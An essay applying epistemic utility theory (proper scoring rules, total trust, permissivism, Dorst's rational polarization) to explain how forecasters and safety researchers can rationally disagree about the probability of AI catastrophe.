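*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines a condition, called total trust, for when you should expect someone else to be at least as accurate as you are. You totally trust a forecaster's estimate if learning only that it is at or above a given level would bring your own estimate to that level or higher, and learning only that it is at or below a given level would bring yours to that level or lower. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when you expect the forecaster's estimate to be at least as accurate as yours under every strictly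 proper measure for estimates.

Total trust doesn't require adopting every forecast unchanged. *Local Trust*, a plain-language account of these results, describes a weather forecaster called Alice. You start with a credence of 0.40 in rain. You know that when Alice is 75% confident of rain, it rains only 70% of the time, and that her other forecasts are reliable. If she announces 75%, you should move to 70%. Before hearing her forecast, you expect a Brier score of 0.240 from your own credence, about 0.146 from hers, and 0.145 from hers after your correction. You expect her to be much more accurate than you are now, and you expect your correction to improve her accuracy slightly.

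The same reasoning applies to the two experts before they compare notes. If the concerned expert knows that the sceptic has an excellent forecasting record, she may expect him to be more accurate than she is, whatever his credence turns out to be. If she then learns only that his credence is 0.001 or lower and keeps hers at 0.20, she didn't totally trust him on this question, and under at least one strictly proper measure she already expected him to do worse than she would. She needs a reason other than immodesty for that low opinion of his judgement, such as a belief that skill with short-range questions doesn't carry over to this one.

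### Why an immodest person should look at new evidence

A person can also describe her own future credence without knowing what number it will be. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey left another in an unpublished note.

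The proof depends on a simple comparison. Someone who acts without looking has to choose one act to cover every result the evidence might have shown. Someone who looks can choose the best act for each result, and she is still free to choose the same act every time. Write f(j, k) for the value of act j if the evidence shows result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then:

sum over k of [the largest f(j, k) for that k] ≥ the largest, over j, of [the sum over k of f(j, k)]

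The left side is the expected value of looking first, and the right side is the expected value of acting immediately. They are equal only when the same act is best whatever the result.

For example, suppose a precaution costs 15 units and would prevent a loss of 100. At a credence of 0.20, the concerned expert expects a net gain of 5 from taking it. If she can first learn the well-informed forecaster's credence, she will take the precaution if it is 0.60, for an expected gain of 45, and refuse if it is 0.10. She gives the first case a probability of 0.2, so her expected gain rises to 0.2 × 45 = 9. If the precaution cost only 5, she would take it in both cases, and learning the forecaster's credence would have no value for this decision.

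Good's reasoning also covers accuracy, if we treat holding a credence as the act and its accuracy as the utility. In the Bayes' rule example, before either expert knows whether the laboratory will get the worrying result, the concerned expert expects that finding out will cut her Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.118. The sceptic expects his to fall from 0.000999 to 0.000997. Both should want to find out, although the sceptic expects almost no gain in accuracy.

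Good's proof is about what to expect before the evidence arrives. As Schoenfield notes, it doesn't cover someone who already has the evidence but can't tell what it supports. The proof can't rule out that she would be more accurate if she ignored part of it.

### Changing one's mind

Immodesty can't be a reason never to change one's mind, because an immodest person can expect her future credence to be better than her present one. Philosophers call a person conciliatory if she moves towards the view of an equally able person who disagrees with her, and steadfast if she keeps her own. The concerned expert ends up immodest in either case. Suppose she is conciliatory and moves from 0.20 to 0.10 after talking to the sceptic. She now expects a Brier score of 0.09 from her new credence and 0.10 from her old one. If she is steadfast and stays at 0.20, she expects 0.16 from that credence and 0.17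 from the one she declined to adopt.

She therefore can't defend staying at 0.20 by pointing out that she expects it to be the most accurate. She calculated that expectation using 0.20, the credence in dispute, and if she had moved to 0.10, she would expect 0.10 to be the most accurate.

Before the conversation, she can compare plans for responding to whatever she hears. Schoenfield describes Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's proof that a coherent person expects the most accuracy from a plan to update by Bayes' rule. The proof requires her to be certain that she will learn a given proposition exactly when it is true. If she thinks the sceptic is more likely to report a very low credence when there is no danger, then under this plan she lowers her own when he reports one. If she thinks he would report the same number either way, she keeps hers unchanged. An immodest person could expect either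 response to be the most accurate, depending on what she thinks his opinion indicates.

### Rivals with more opinions, or fewer

The usual definition of immodesty also assumes that everyone has credences in the same propositions. In *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, Pérez Carballo (2023) asks whether a person could expect to do better than rivals who have credences in more or fewer propositions than she does.

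Under the Brier score, the concerned expert should often wish she had fewer opinions, because each uncertain opinion adds to her expected penalty and having no opinion adds nothing. Suppose she divides her 0.20 credence in catastrophe equally between one caused by AIs acting against human wishes and one caused by people misusing AI. With credences of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, she expects a total penalty of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34. If she had considered only catastrophe and no catastrophe, she would expect 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If her only opinion were that a catastrophe either will or won't happen, she would expect a penalty of 0.

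The spherical score can avoid this if we treat it as a reward to add up over the possibilities. Someone then expects a higher score from having more detailed credences. But a person with fewer opinions may then rate some rivals who make finer distinctions above herself. She can't calculate a definite expected score for such a rival, because her credences don't cover everything the rival has opinions about. Pérez Carballo therefore looks at the highest and lowest expected scores that her credences allow. No measure lets every coherent person expect to do strictly better than every such rival on the highest estimate of the rival's score, and no continuous measure does so even on the lowest.

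The two experts answer the same question, so each can expect to be more accurate than the other. But neither can claim on this basis to be in a better epistemic position than someone who distinguishes fifty routes to catastrophe, or someone who has no opinion about catastrophe.

### What the average is worth

Halfway between the experts' credences lies 0.1005. This table compares it with each expert's own credence, and with tossing a coin to decide which expert to follow:

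| Credence in catastrophe | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Concerned expert expects | Sceptic expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.041 |
| Average, 0.1005 | 0.809 | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.011 |
| Sceptical, 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Coin toss (mean score) | 0.819 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.021 |

Each expert expects the average of the two credences to be less accurate than their own but more accurate than the other expert's. The same holds under any strictly proper scoring rule that rewards being closer to the truth, because each expert expects a credence to score worse the further it is from their own. Neither has an accuracy-based reason to move to the average, but each should prefer that an outsider adopt the average rather than the other expert's credence.

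The comparison with the coin toss doesn't depend on either expert's credence. Whether or not a catastrophe happens, the average scores 0.0099 better than the mean of the two experts' scores. To see why, write a and b for the two credences, m for their average, and x for the truth value. Then:

½(x − a)² + ½(x − b)² = (x − m)² + ((a − b) ÷ 2)²

The last term is the square of half the gap between the experts, or 0.0995² ≈ 0.0099, and it doesn't contain x. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) gives the general result, sometimes called the Diversity Prediction Theorem, for a group of any size. Under squared error, adopting the group's average is better in expectation than deferring to a member picked at random. Both camps must therefore accept that an outsider who would otherwise pick between them at random should use the average.

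That guarantee doesn't hold for every strictly proper rule. Under the spherical score, if a catastrophe happens, the average gets a penalty of about 0.889, while the coin toss has a lower expected penalty of 0.878. Both experts still expect the average to do better, but they can no longer promise the outsider that it will do better whether or not a catastrophe happens.

### Choosing a compromise

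The coin toss gives outsiders a reason to use the average, but two people who have to act together need a compromise that both can accept. In 2011 the philosopher Sarah Moss proposed that they choose the credence whose expected accuracy, averaged over both people, is highest.

If both experts use the same strictly proper rule, this procedure gives 0.1005, the average of their credences. For any credence, the average of the two experts' expected scores equals the score that a person with a credence of 0.1005 would expect it to get. That person would expect her own credence to score best, so 0.1005 has the best average expected score.

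The compromise changes if the two experts measure accuracy differently. If the concerned expert uses the logarithmic score and the sceptic uses the Brier score, the credence with the best average expected score is about 0.158. This is much nearer to the concerned expert's credence because the logarithmic score heavily penalises low credences in true propositions. *Epistemic Value and Epistemic Compromise* (2013), a reply to Moss, describes her as rejecting the view that equally able people should split the difference. *Why Average When You Can Stack?* (Kinney 2021) lists her among those who argue for averaging a group's credences. Moss's proposal fits both descriptions, depending on whether the people involved share a measure.

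The case with different measures also shows a weakness in averaging the two experts' expected scores. Someone has to decide how many points on the sceptic's scale are worth one point on the other expert's, and it is hard to see what could make one answer right. If the sceptic doubled all his Brier penalties, he would still prefer exactly the same credences, but the compromise would fall from 0.158 to about 0.136.

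Averaging is also only one way to combine opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey several in *Opinion Pooling*, including methods that multiply credences instead of adding them. One of these takes the geometric mean of the two experts' odds, which gives a credence of about 0.016. Under the logarithmic score, this is sure to beat the coin toss, by about 0.096 in either outcome. The ordinary average is also sure to beat it, but by an amount that depends on the outcome. The concerned expert expects the ordinary average, 0.1005, to score better than 0.016, and the sceptic expects the reverse. They can agree that an outsider should use either method instead of a coin, but still disagree about which one, for the same reason that they disagreed originally.

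### Jurors who trust the jury more than themselves

In some groups, members have a reason not to compromise even though they each trust the group more than themselves. Daoust imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who all hear the same evidence and vote without discussing it. Each judges evidence differently and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, under which a majority of equally reliable voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, does better than any one of them.

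A juror called Nicolas knows all this. He could give up his own method of judging evidence because the majority's is better, but if every juror did so, the jury would have nothing to base a verdict on. He could apply all 99 methods himself, but at five minutes each that would take more than eight hours. Daoust thinks Nicolas should keep his own method, vote accordingly, and accept the verdict when the court announces it. Until then Nicolas uses a method he considers second best, so Daoust calls him modest and concludes that modesty is sometimes permissible.

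One might object that Nicolas could vote by his old method without endorsing it. Daoust replies that in some institutions people can only vote as they believe, and gives the fanciful example of a court that reads its jurors' beliefs from brain implants. Even where jurors can vote insincerely, the public may stop trusting juries that convict people whom no juror believes guilty.

Daoust limits the argument to people with ordinary mental capacities, and to methods of forming beliefs rather than to credences. It is therefore compatible with the immodesty that strictly proper scoring rules produce. If Nicolas has a credence of 0.9 that the defendant is guilty, he expects a Brier score of 0.09 from it and a worse score from any other number. He also expects a score close to zero from becoming certain of whatever the majority decides, but he doesn't know yet what that will be.

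The two camps can't rely much on Condorcet's jury theorem, because nobody knows how often either camp is right about questions like this one, and people who have read the same arguments are likely to make the same mistakes. A vote would also hide the disagreement, since both experts would vote no.

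## How both camps could be rational

A person who ignored half of what she knew could still be coherent and immodest, so calling the two experts rational must also mean that each has a credence their evidence allows. This could be true of both experts because they have different evidence, because they judge the same evidence by different but acceptable standards, or because the evidence is ambiguous, so even a rational person can't be sure what to conclude from it.

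### Different evidence

Let E₁ be everything the concerned expert knows that bears on catastrophe, and E₂ everything the sceptic knows. Both can be rational if E₁ and E₂ differ, 0.20 is a rational credence given E₁, and 0.001 is a rational credence given E₂. This doesn't require any single body of evidence to allow more than one rational credence. A detective who has seen the fingerprints and one who hasn't can disagree about a suspect, even if each has the only credence their evidence allows.

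The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that people rarely share all their evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, discusses this point using the example of a jury. The jurors all know the same facts about the crime, but each has a lifetime of other experience that may affect what they should believe about the suspect. The two camps could differ similarly. A safety researcher may have watched models misbehave in ways that are hard to convey in a paper, and a superforecaster may have learned from hundreds of past questions how rarely dramatic predictions come true.

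If the two experts started with the same prior, these differences would have to explain why her odds of catastrophe are about 250 times his. For example, both might have started at 0.016. Her private evidence would then have to be about 16 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and his would have to be about 16 times as likely if it isn't. Four independent observations, each twice as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, would produce a factor of 16, so the private evidence need not be dramatic. The observations do have to be independent, because ten colleagues who report the same odd behaviour in the same model provide little more evidence than one.

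Schoenfield doubts that unshared evidence can explain every reasonable disagreement. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, although they can all read most of the relevant evidence in books and papers. Counting their other experiences as evidence too would make it hard to say who is better informed. If knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counts as evidence about dinosaurs, a philosopher who shops a lot might have more evidence than a palaeontologist. With AI, it really is hard to say whose experience is relevant, because someone who has forecast well a year ahead may or may not forecast well over the next eighty years.

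In the 2023 collaboration, the camps had two months to exchange what they knew, and their forecasts hardly changed. If they still disagreed because of unshared evidence, most of that evidence must have been hard to put into words.

### Different standards

Suppose instead that the experts share all their evidence. Whether both can still be rational depends on whether uniqueness is true. Richard Feldman introduced the uniqueness thesis in a paper that circulated for years before its publication in 2007. He held that a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions, and at most one attitude towards any proposition. Roger White's 2005 version concerns people: given someone's total evidence, there is only one rational attitude for them to take to a proposition. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, show that these definitions run together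 several claims. Put in terms of credences, the claims are:

- A body of evidence supports a proposition to one specific degree.
- A body of evidence justifies at most one credence in a proposition.
- Everyone who has that evidence may hold at most one credence in the proposition.

Someone could accept that the evidence justifies a credence of exactly 0.7 and still allow people to hold 0.69 or 0.71, since nobody can work out the right credence to many decimal places. This mild permissivism wouldn't make both experts rational, because no reasonable margin of error covers both 0.001 and 0.20. Defending both requires Titelbaum and Kopec's more radical view that evidence often supports a proposition only relative to a method of reasoning.

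A Bayesian can represent a method of reasoning as a hypothetical prior, the credences a person would have without any evidence about the world. Evidence E supports H for that person if H is more probable given E than without it, according to her hypothetical prior. Objective Bayesians, as Titelbaum and Kopec use the term, think only one hypothetical prior is rational, while subjective Bayesians think several are. If subjective Bayesians are right, the two experts can have the same total evidence E and both be rational, as long as their hypothetical priors P₁ and P₂ are both rational, with P₁(H | E) = 0.20 and P₂(H | E) = 0.001.

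The same evidence can even support opposite conclusions for two such people. This may be why participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk. The camps also disagreed openly about how much weight a theoretical argument deserves without real cases to support it, which looks like a difference in standards.

Schoenfield's main theoretical argument for permissivism is that nothing seems to determine a single rational credence. Uniqueness implies, for example, that there is exactly one rational credence for anyone with your evidence to have in the proposition that more than three hundred elephants exist. But general principles, such as inferring the best explanation or matching known chances, don't determine that credence, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept a vast number of unexplained facts about which credences are rational.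 Carnap tried to find principles that would determine rational credences, but Schoenfield thinks he failed. It is hard to see, for instance, what would make one value of λ in Carnap's λ-methods the only rational one.

This argument supports a narrow range of permissible credences better than a wide one. Even if no principle can choose between 0.031 and 0.032, some principle might exclude 0.001 or 0.20. Permissivism claims only that some bodies of evidence allow several credences, and the evidence about AI might not be one of them. Gideon Rosen, from whom Schoenfield takes the dinosaur example, gives a reason to think it might be one. If one side is unreasonable, we should be able to identify its mistake, or a principle that it would be silly to reject. In two months of debate, nobody accused of such a mistake admitted it. That is some evidence for permissivism about AI, but people often fail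 to admit mistakes.

Kelly also defends permissivism. On his university web page, *Online Papers*, he describes his essay "Evidence Can Be Permissive" as an argument against uniqueness, written in reply to White. But *Is Epistemic Permissivism Intuitive* argues that the examples usually given for permissivism do not support it, even at first sight.

One argument for uniqueness appeals to the objectivity of science. Scientists often agree about which theories the evidence supports, and uniqueness would explain this, since they would all be responding to the same relation between evidence and theory. If several standards were rational, agreement would be harder to explain and some disputes might be impossible to resolve. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that scientists who begin with different standards can still reach agreement by consulting each other. They add that a defender of uniqueness can't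 argue from the claim that rational people would agree even without consulting each other, because that claim is nearly the uniqueness thesis itself. The argument from science is also weaker for AI risk, where there is little agreement to explain. White also objects that permissivism makes it arbitrary which standard a person ends up with.

### Why a standard Bayesian can't foresee a change of mind

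Rational people with different evidence or different standards can disagree widely, and hearing the same news can even drive them further apart. But these differences don't explain how a rational person could predict a change in their own opinion. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion about whether philosophers were right to distinguish statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on facts. But he knew that most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict which view he would come to hold at each university, even though choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about whether the distinction was sound.

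Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that standard Bayesian theory treats such predictable changes as irrational. A standard Bayesian learns the true answer to some question, knows exactly what she has learned, and updates by Bayes' rule. Her present credence must then equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Philosophers call this condition Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. When she is about to learn whether E is true, the proof takes one line:

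P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H)

Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of landing heads. The overall chance of heads is 60%. Your credence that the coin is fair should fall from 0.50 to about 0.417 if it lands heads and rise to 0.625 if it lands tails. The average is your original credence, since 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.50. In the Bayes' rule example, the laboratory's result has a 32% chance of moving the concerned expert to 0.50 and a 68% chance of moving her down to about 0.059, so her average is still 0.20. If she expected a year at a safety laboratory to leave her at 0.30 on average, as a standard Bayesian she should already be at 0.30.

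Dorst thinks that people break this rule all the time. Suppose Nathan is about to start following American politics. He gives a probability of 0.5 each to the claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between them, so he also gives 0.5 to their being both true or both false. But he knows that he will probably become either a Republican who accepts both or a Democrat who rejects both. If he is 80% sure that he will end up at least 70% confident that the claims are both true or both false, his expected future credence in that is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, above his current 0.5.

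### Doubt about what is rational

Dorst's solution is to allow rational people to doubt whether they have been rational. Evidence is ambiguous in this sense when someone who responds to it rationally isn't certain which credence is rational, even if she knows what her own credence is. Dorst (2018) had already argued in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that such rational doubt is pervasive.

Dorst uses the idea behind Good's proof about free evidence to test which changes of credence could be rational. A change passes if, for any decision, the person would rather use her later credences than her present ones. This amounts to total trust, as defined earlier, in her later credences, so she also expects them to be at least as accurate as her present ones. Passing the test also protects her from a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

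A change can pass this test and still break Reflection. For example, a person might give a credence of 0.5 to each of two possible situations, good and bad. In the good situation she gets a clear sign and becomes certain that she is in it. In the bad one she gets no sign and stays at 0.5. Before she knows which will happen, her expected later credence in the good situation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, not her current 0.5. Yet her expected inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, falls from 0.25 to 0.125, because she will be exactly right in the good situation and no less accurate in the bad one.

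A standard Bayesian will object that she should notice when she gets no sign and conclude that she is in the bad situation. Dorst replies that the objection assumes people can always tell what they have and haven't learned. If they sometimes can't, she may reasonably wonder whether she has missed a sign that should have made her certain.

Dorst proves that without ambiguity, a change of credence passes the test exactly when it satisfies Reflection, but that with ambiguity, a change can pass the test and still be predictable, in violation of Reflection. Dorst therefore calls ambiguity "necessary and sufficient" for predictable polarization to be rational in the preprint of *Rational Polarization*. The theorems cover cases with finitely many possibilities, and they don't determine which of a person's credences will move or how far. "Predictable" here means that a person expects a shift on average,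 which is weaker than being able to predict it confidently.

### The word search

To show how ambiguity might arise in practice, Dorst imagines that Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P-A-ET, with one letter missing at each dash, can be completed to make an English word. (This one makes "planet".) A fair coin has determined which puzzle she gets. If it landed heads, there is a word to find, and if tails, there isn't. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads, and when there is a word she has an even chance of finding it.

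If she finds a word, she knows that she should be certain. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious. In Dorst's model, strings with a solution look slightly more "word-like", and she should respond to this even though she can't be sure that she has noticed it. The table compares this model with the standard one:

| What happens | Chance | Rational credence in heads, standard model | Rational credence in heads, Dorst's model |
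|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The expected Brier score is lower in Dorst's model (0.083) than in the standard model (0.167), so Haley should prefer Dorst's if it is available to her. Her credence always moves towards the truth, but it rises by an average of 0.33 if the coin landed heads and there is a word, and falls by only 0.17 if it landed tails and there is none. Thomas does the same task with the coin reversed, so that there is a word only if it landed tails, and he should expect his credence in heads to fall. They see different letters, and neither needs a special standard of reasoning. In each situation the model gives each of them only one rational credence, so the model is compatible with uniqueness.

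Over many independent coins, Haley's average credence in heads should rise to about 0.58, which would make her almost certain that more than half of them landed heads. Thomas would become almost certain of the opposite. But this stronger kind of polarization fails Dorst's original test. If Haley is 90% sure now that she will end up at least 90% confident, and she trusts her future self, her credence should already be at least 0.81, not 0.5. Dorst proves that a person who trusts each step in such a series must also trust the final result, so Haley cannot trust every step.

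Dorst therefore relaxes the test. Haley has to trust her later credences only on questions she should care about, such as how the coins landed, and she may forget the letters after each puzzle. While she remembers them, she wonders whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Once she has forgotten them, the credence she ended up with is the best guide she has, so she keeps it and stops doubting it. She then expects each step to make her more accurate about the coins, but the series can, with as high a probability as you like, leave her as confident as you like.

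### The experiment

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant judged four coin tosses. Half the design used word searches, and the other half used draws from an urn, where the evidence could be weak but was easy to interpret. In the urn version, the toss determined whether the urn held one black marble and one of another colour, or no black marble. Some participants got a solvable word search, or an urn with a black marble, when the coin landed heads, and others got one when it landed tails.

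| Task | Average credence in heads when heads gave the clearer evidence | Average credence in heads when tails gave the clearer evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The word searches pushed people further apart, as Dorst predicted. The difference between the gaps was too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval about 7 to 23 points). The group averages in the word-search task also moved closer to the truth overall.

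The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that these people were rational. In Dorst's model, someone who misses a word should still be more confident that there is one than someone who faces an unsolvable string. Among participants who said they had found no word, average confidence was 42% when there was one and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simple model puts the rational figures at 67% and 33%. Dorst suspected that people were misreporting what they had found, and instead counted them as finding a word only if they were 100% confident. The averages were then 52% and 45%, a statistically significant difference, but Dorst hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

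When the string had no solution, average credences stayed close to 50%, possibly because people gave too little weight to their failure to find a word. The urn task shows that a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence can't explain the whole gap. But participants knew the exact contents of the urns, whereas they had to guess how good they were at word puzzles. If they underestimated their skill, they would learn too little from an unsuccessful search and polarize by mistake.

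### Objections to the model

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard Bayesian answer to the word search, which is that Haley should update on the answer to the most detailed question she can always answer with certainty, such as whether she found a word. Her average credence then stays at 0.5. A defender of this view can also call the comparison in the table unfair, because Dorst's Haley responds to a difference between strings that the standard Haley ignores. Dorst replies that this objection assumes anyone who can respond to a difference can also identify it with certainty. His reply is plausible, since people do seem able to respond to a face or a tone of voice without being sure what they noticed. But it doesn't show that 2/3 is the rational response to a word-like string.

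Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst, argues in the opposite direction. He starts from the claim that rational people can't expect their evidence to push them in a chosen direction, and concludes that evidence can't be ambiguous in this way. The theorem doesn't settle which of them is right. It shows only that we must give up one of three claims: that rational changes of credence pass Dorst's test, that evidence is never ambiguous, and that rational people can sometimes expect to drift.

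The relaxed test is the most doubtful part. Dorst suspects that predictable polarization would become impossible again if Haley had to trust her later self about both how the coins landed and which credences about them are rational. He sees no fault in caring only about the coins. But if Haley knows that the series will probably mislead her, it seems odd to call her fully rational for continuing just because each step looks good at the time.

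### Which account fits the AI split

Dorst's cases come from politics, religion and philosophy. Dorst doesn't apply the model to AI risk, and doing so assumes that searching for a flaw in an argument is like searching for a word. In MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst gives the example of two studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deters crime. People look harder for flaws in the study that surprises them. If they find one, they know what to make of the study, and if they don't, they are left unsure. In one of Dorst's simulations, two groups started with credences of 0.5, and each was better at finding flaws in evidence against one side. They chose which studies to examine based on how much accuracy they expected to gain, and ended with average credences of about 0.60 and 0.39.

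Sceptics of AI risk might similarly become expert at spotting artificial set-ups in experiments where a model deceives its testers, while concerned researchers become expert at spotting gaps in reports that a safeguard works. Each group could learn something real from every paper, forget most of the details, and end up with very different views from the other. Karger and colleagues suspect a search for confirming evidence, and if the groups do diverge in this way, some of that search could be rational.

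The 2023 collaboration fits this story in one respect. The participants understood each other's arguments and agreed about many smaller questions but not about the overall risk, just as Haley and Thomas could agree about particular coins and still disagree about most of them. But different priors would produce the same pattern, and the camps were already far apart when the collaboration began, so it provides no evidence of the foreseeable drift that only Dorst's model would make rational. The clustering of beliefs in Field's survey does not resemble Nathan's case either. Whether AIs will have goals of their own plainly bears on whether we could switch them off, so a standard Bayesian would expect those beliefs to go together.

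Different standards, and to a lesser extent unshared experience, therefore seem to best explain how both camps could be rational. They explain why the camps failed to converge without requiring a new theory of updating, and the camps' dispute about theoretical arguments is direct evidence that their standards differ. Researchers could test this by giving both camps the same short file about an invented technology, so that neither could draw on outside information. If the camps still drew different conclusions, they would be using different standards, though no experiment could show that both standards are permissible. If unshared experience matters more, forecasters who spent a year in a safety laboratory should move towards the concerned camp, and safety researchers who spent a year forecasting should move away from it.

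Researchers could start testing Dorst's account by asking people about to join a safety laboratory or a forecasting group for their current credence in catastrophe and the credence they expect to have in three years. Asking before they join would help address a reader's objection to Dorst's political examples, that liberals may choose to go to college instead of college making people liberal. If the newcomers expected their credences to drift, researchers would also have to find out whether the drift was rational. They could give both camps arguments with and without planted flaws, and check whether people who find no flaw are still more suspicious of the flawed arguments.

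## Whether rational credences are worth having if several are allowed

If both experts can be rational because they judge the evidence by different standards, a rational person may end up with a credence of 0.20 or 0.001, and one of these will prove much less accurate than the other. Sophie Horowitz argues that most permissivists can't explain why anyone who wants accurate beliefs should then care about being rational.

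### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines a company that offers to scramble your little brother's brain, gently, so that he will always believe what his evidence supports. This sounds like a good present, because we expect the treatment to improve his beliefs. Horowitz wants to know why it would. As Pettigrew sets it out in *How permissive is rationality?* (2021), her argument runs roughly as follows:

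1. Rational credences are better than irrational ones. A theory of rationality should therefore identify some good feature that all rational credences have and all irrational ones lack.
2. If every coherent credence is rational, immodesty is such a feature, because under strictly proper measures coherent people have it and incoherent people don't.
3. If the evidence allows only one rational credence, that credence has the highest expected accuracy by the one correct standard, and no other credence does.
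4. If some coherent credences are rational and others aren't, immodesty doesn't separate them, because people with irrational but coherent credences are immodest too.
5. Expected accuracy doesn't separate them either. A person with one rational credence can expect an irrational credence to be more accurate than another rational one.

Moderate permissivists, who think that coherence is necessary for rationality but not sufficient, therefore have no answer. Horowitz illustrates the last step with evidence that allows any credence from 0.6 to 0.8. A person at 0.8 expects a Brier score of 0.1600 from her own credence, 0.1601 from 0.81 and 0.1700 from 0.7. So she should prefer her brother to have the irrational credence of 0.81 rather than the rational 0.7. Similarly, if the evidence about AI allowed anything from 0.001 to 0.20, the concerned expert would expect the irrational 0.21 to be much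 more accurate than the sceptic's rational 0.001.

Horowitz (2014) concludes in *Evidence as a guide to truth* that evidence can guide us to the truth only if each body of evidence has exactly one ideally rational response.

### Pettigrew's replies

Pettigrew leans towards the view that all coherent credences are rational, but he thinks the moderate view can survive Horowitz's argument. One possible defence is that only the rational credences combine two good features. Suppose the rational credences are the coherent ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Everyone in this range, and nobody outside it, is both immodest and guaranteed a total Brier penalty of no more than 0.72 for a proposition and its negation.

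This works for credences near the middle, but it doesn't help the two experts. The sceptic's total penalty would be 1.996 if a catastrophe happened, so a guarantee loose enough to allow his credence would also allow every other coherent credence from 0.001 to 0.999.

Pettigrew's other defence of the moderate view is based on what all rational people would agree about. If the rational credences run from 0.6 to 0.8, everyone in that range expects 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.81. For any credence outside the range, there is one inside it that they all expect to be more accurate. No credence inside the range has this defect, because the person who holds it expects it to be the most accurate.

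He adds that the fifth step would count just as much against the view that all coherent credences are rational. The concerned expert, with credences of 0.20 in catastrophe and 0.80 in no catastrophe, expects a lower total penalty from the incoherent pair 0.21 and 0.80 (0.3201) than from the sceptic's coherent pair (0.399). Horowitz doesn't treat this as a problem for that view, so she shouldn't treat it as a problem for moderates.

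Pettigrew admits that appealing to what rational people agree on is circular. Someone who asks what is so good about rational credences won't be satisfied to hear that the people who have them recommend them. The same argument could also be made for other ranges, since people with credences from 0.85 to 0.95 all expect 0.85 to be more accurate than 0.80. But Horowitz's answer on behalf of uniqueness is circular too, because it uses the rational credence to show that the rational credence is best.

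He isn't satisfied with immodesty as an answer either. We may excuse arrogance in someone very competent, but it is one more fault in an incompetent person. Likewise, someone who is 99.9999% sure of catastrophe for no good reason expects that credence to be the most accurate, but this expectation doesn't make the credence any better. Pettigrew thinks the real fault of incoherent credences is that some rival is more accurate whatever happens, so holding them guarantees a needless loss of accuracy. *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* also argues that permissivists should explain the value of rationality by the fact that it avoids this kind of sure loss, and that expected accuracy is irrelevant to that value.

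For Pettigrew, rational credences are those without such faults. A moderate who wants to call some coherent credences irrational needs to find another fault, and Pettigrew looks for it in people's attitudes to risk.

### Permissible attitudes to epistemic risk

In "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James wrote that we form beliefs with two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who believes more readily gains more truths but makes more errors, and James thought how to balance the two was a matter of personal preference. Thomas Kelly has used this idea to defend permissivism about all-or-nothing belief. Suppose a true belief gains R points, a false one loses W points, W is greater than R, and suspending judgement scores 0. Believing a proposition is then the best choice when its probability is at least W ÷ (R + W). If R is 1, someone for whom W is 3 should believe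 at 75%, while someone for whom W is 9 should wait until 90%. If the evidence makes a proposition 80% likely, the first person should believe it and the second should suspend judgement.

Horowitz asks in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* whether James's idea supports permissivism. Pettigrew credits her with the point that the argument for permissivism from this idea doesn't extend to credences. If the evidence makes something 80% likely, every strictly proper measure of accuracy recommends a credence of exactly 0.80.

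Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, therefore leaves the measure of accuracy alone and brings risk into the choice of a prior. Before she has any evidence, a person has no probabilities with which to calculate expected accuracy, so she needs a rule that works without them. In the simplest case, Pettigrew uses one devised by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which considers only the best and worst possible results. For Brier penalties, she should choose the credence with the lowest value of:

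λ × (penalty in the better case) + (1 − λ) × (penalty in the worse case)

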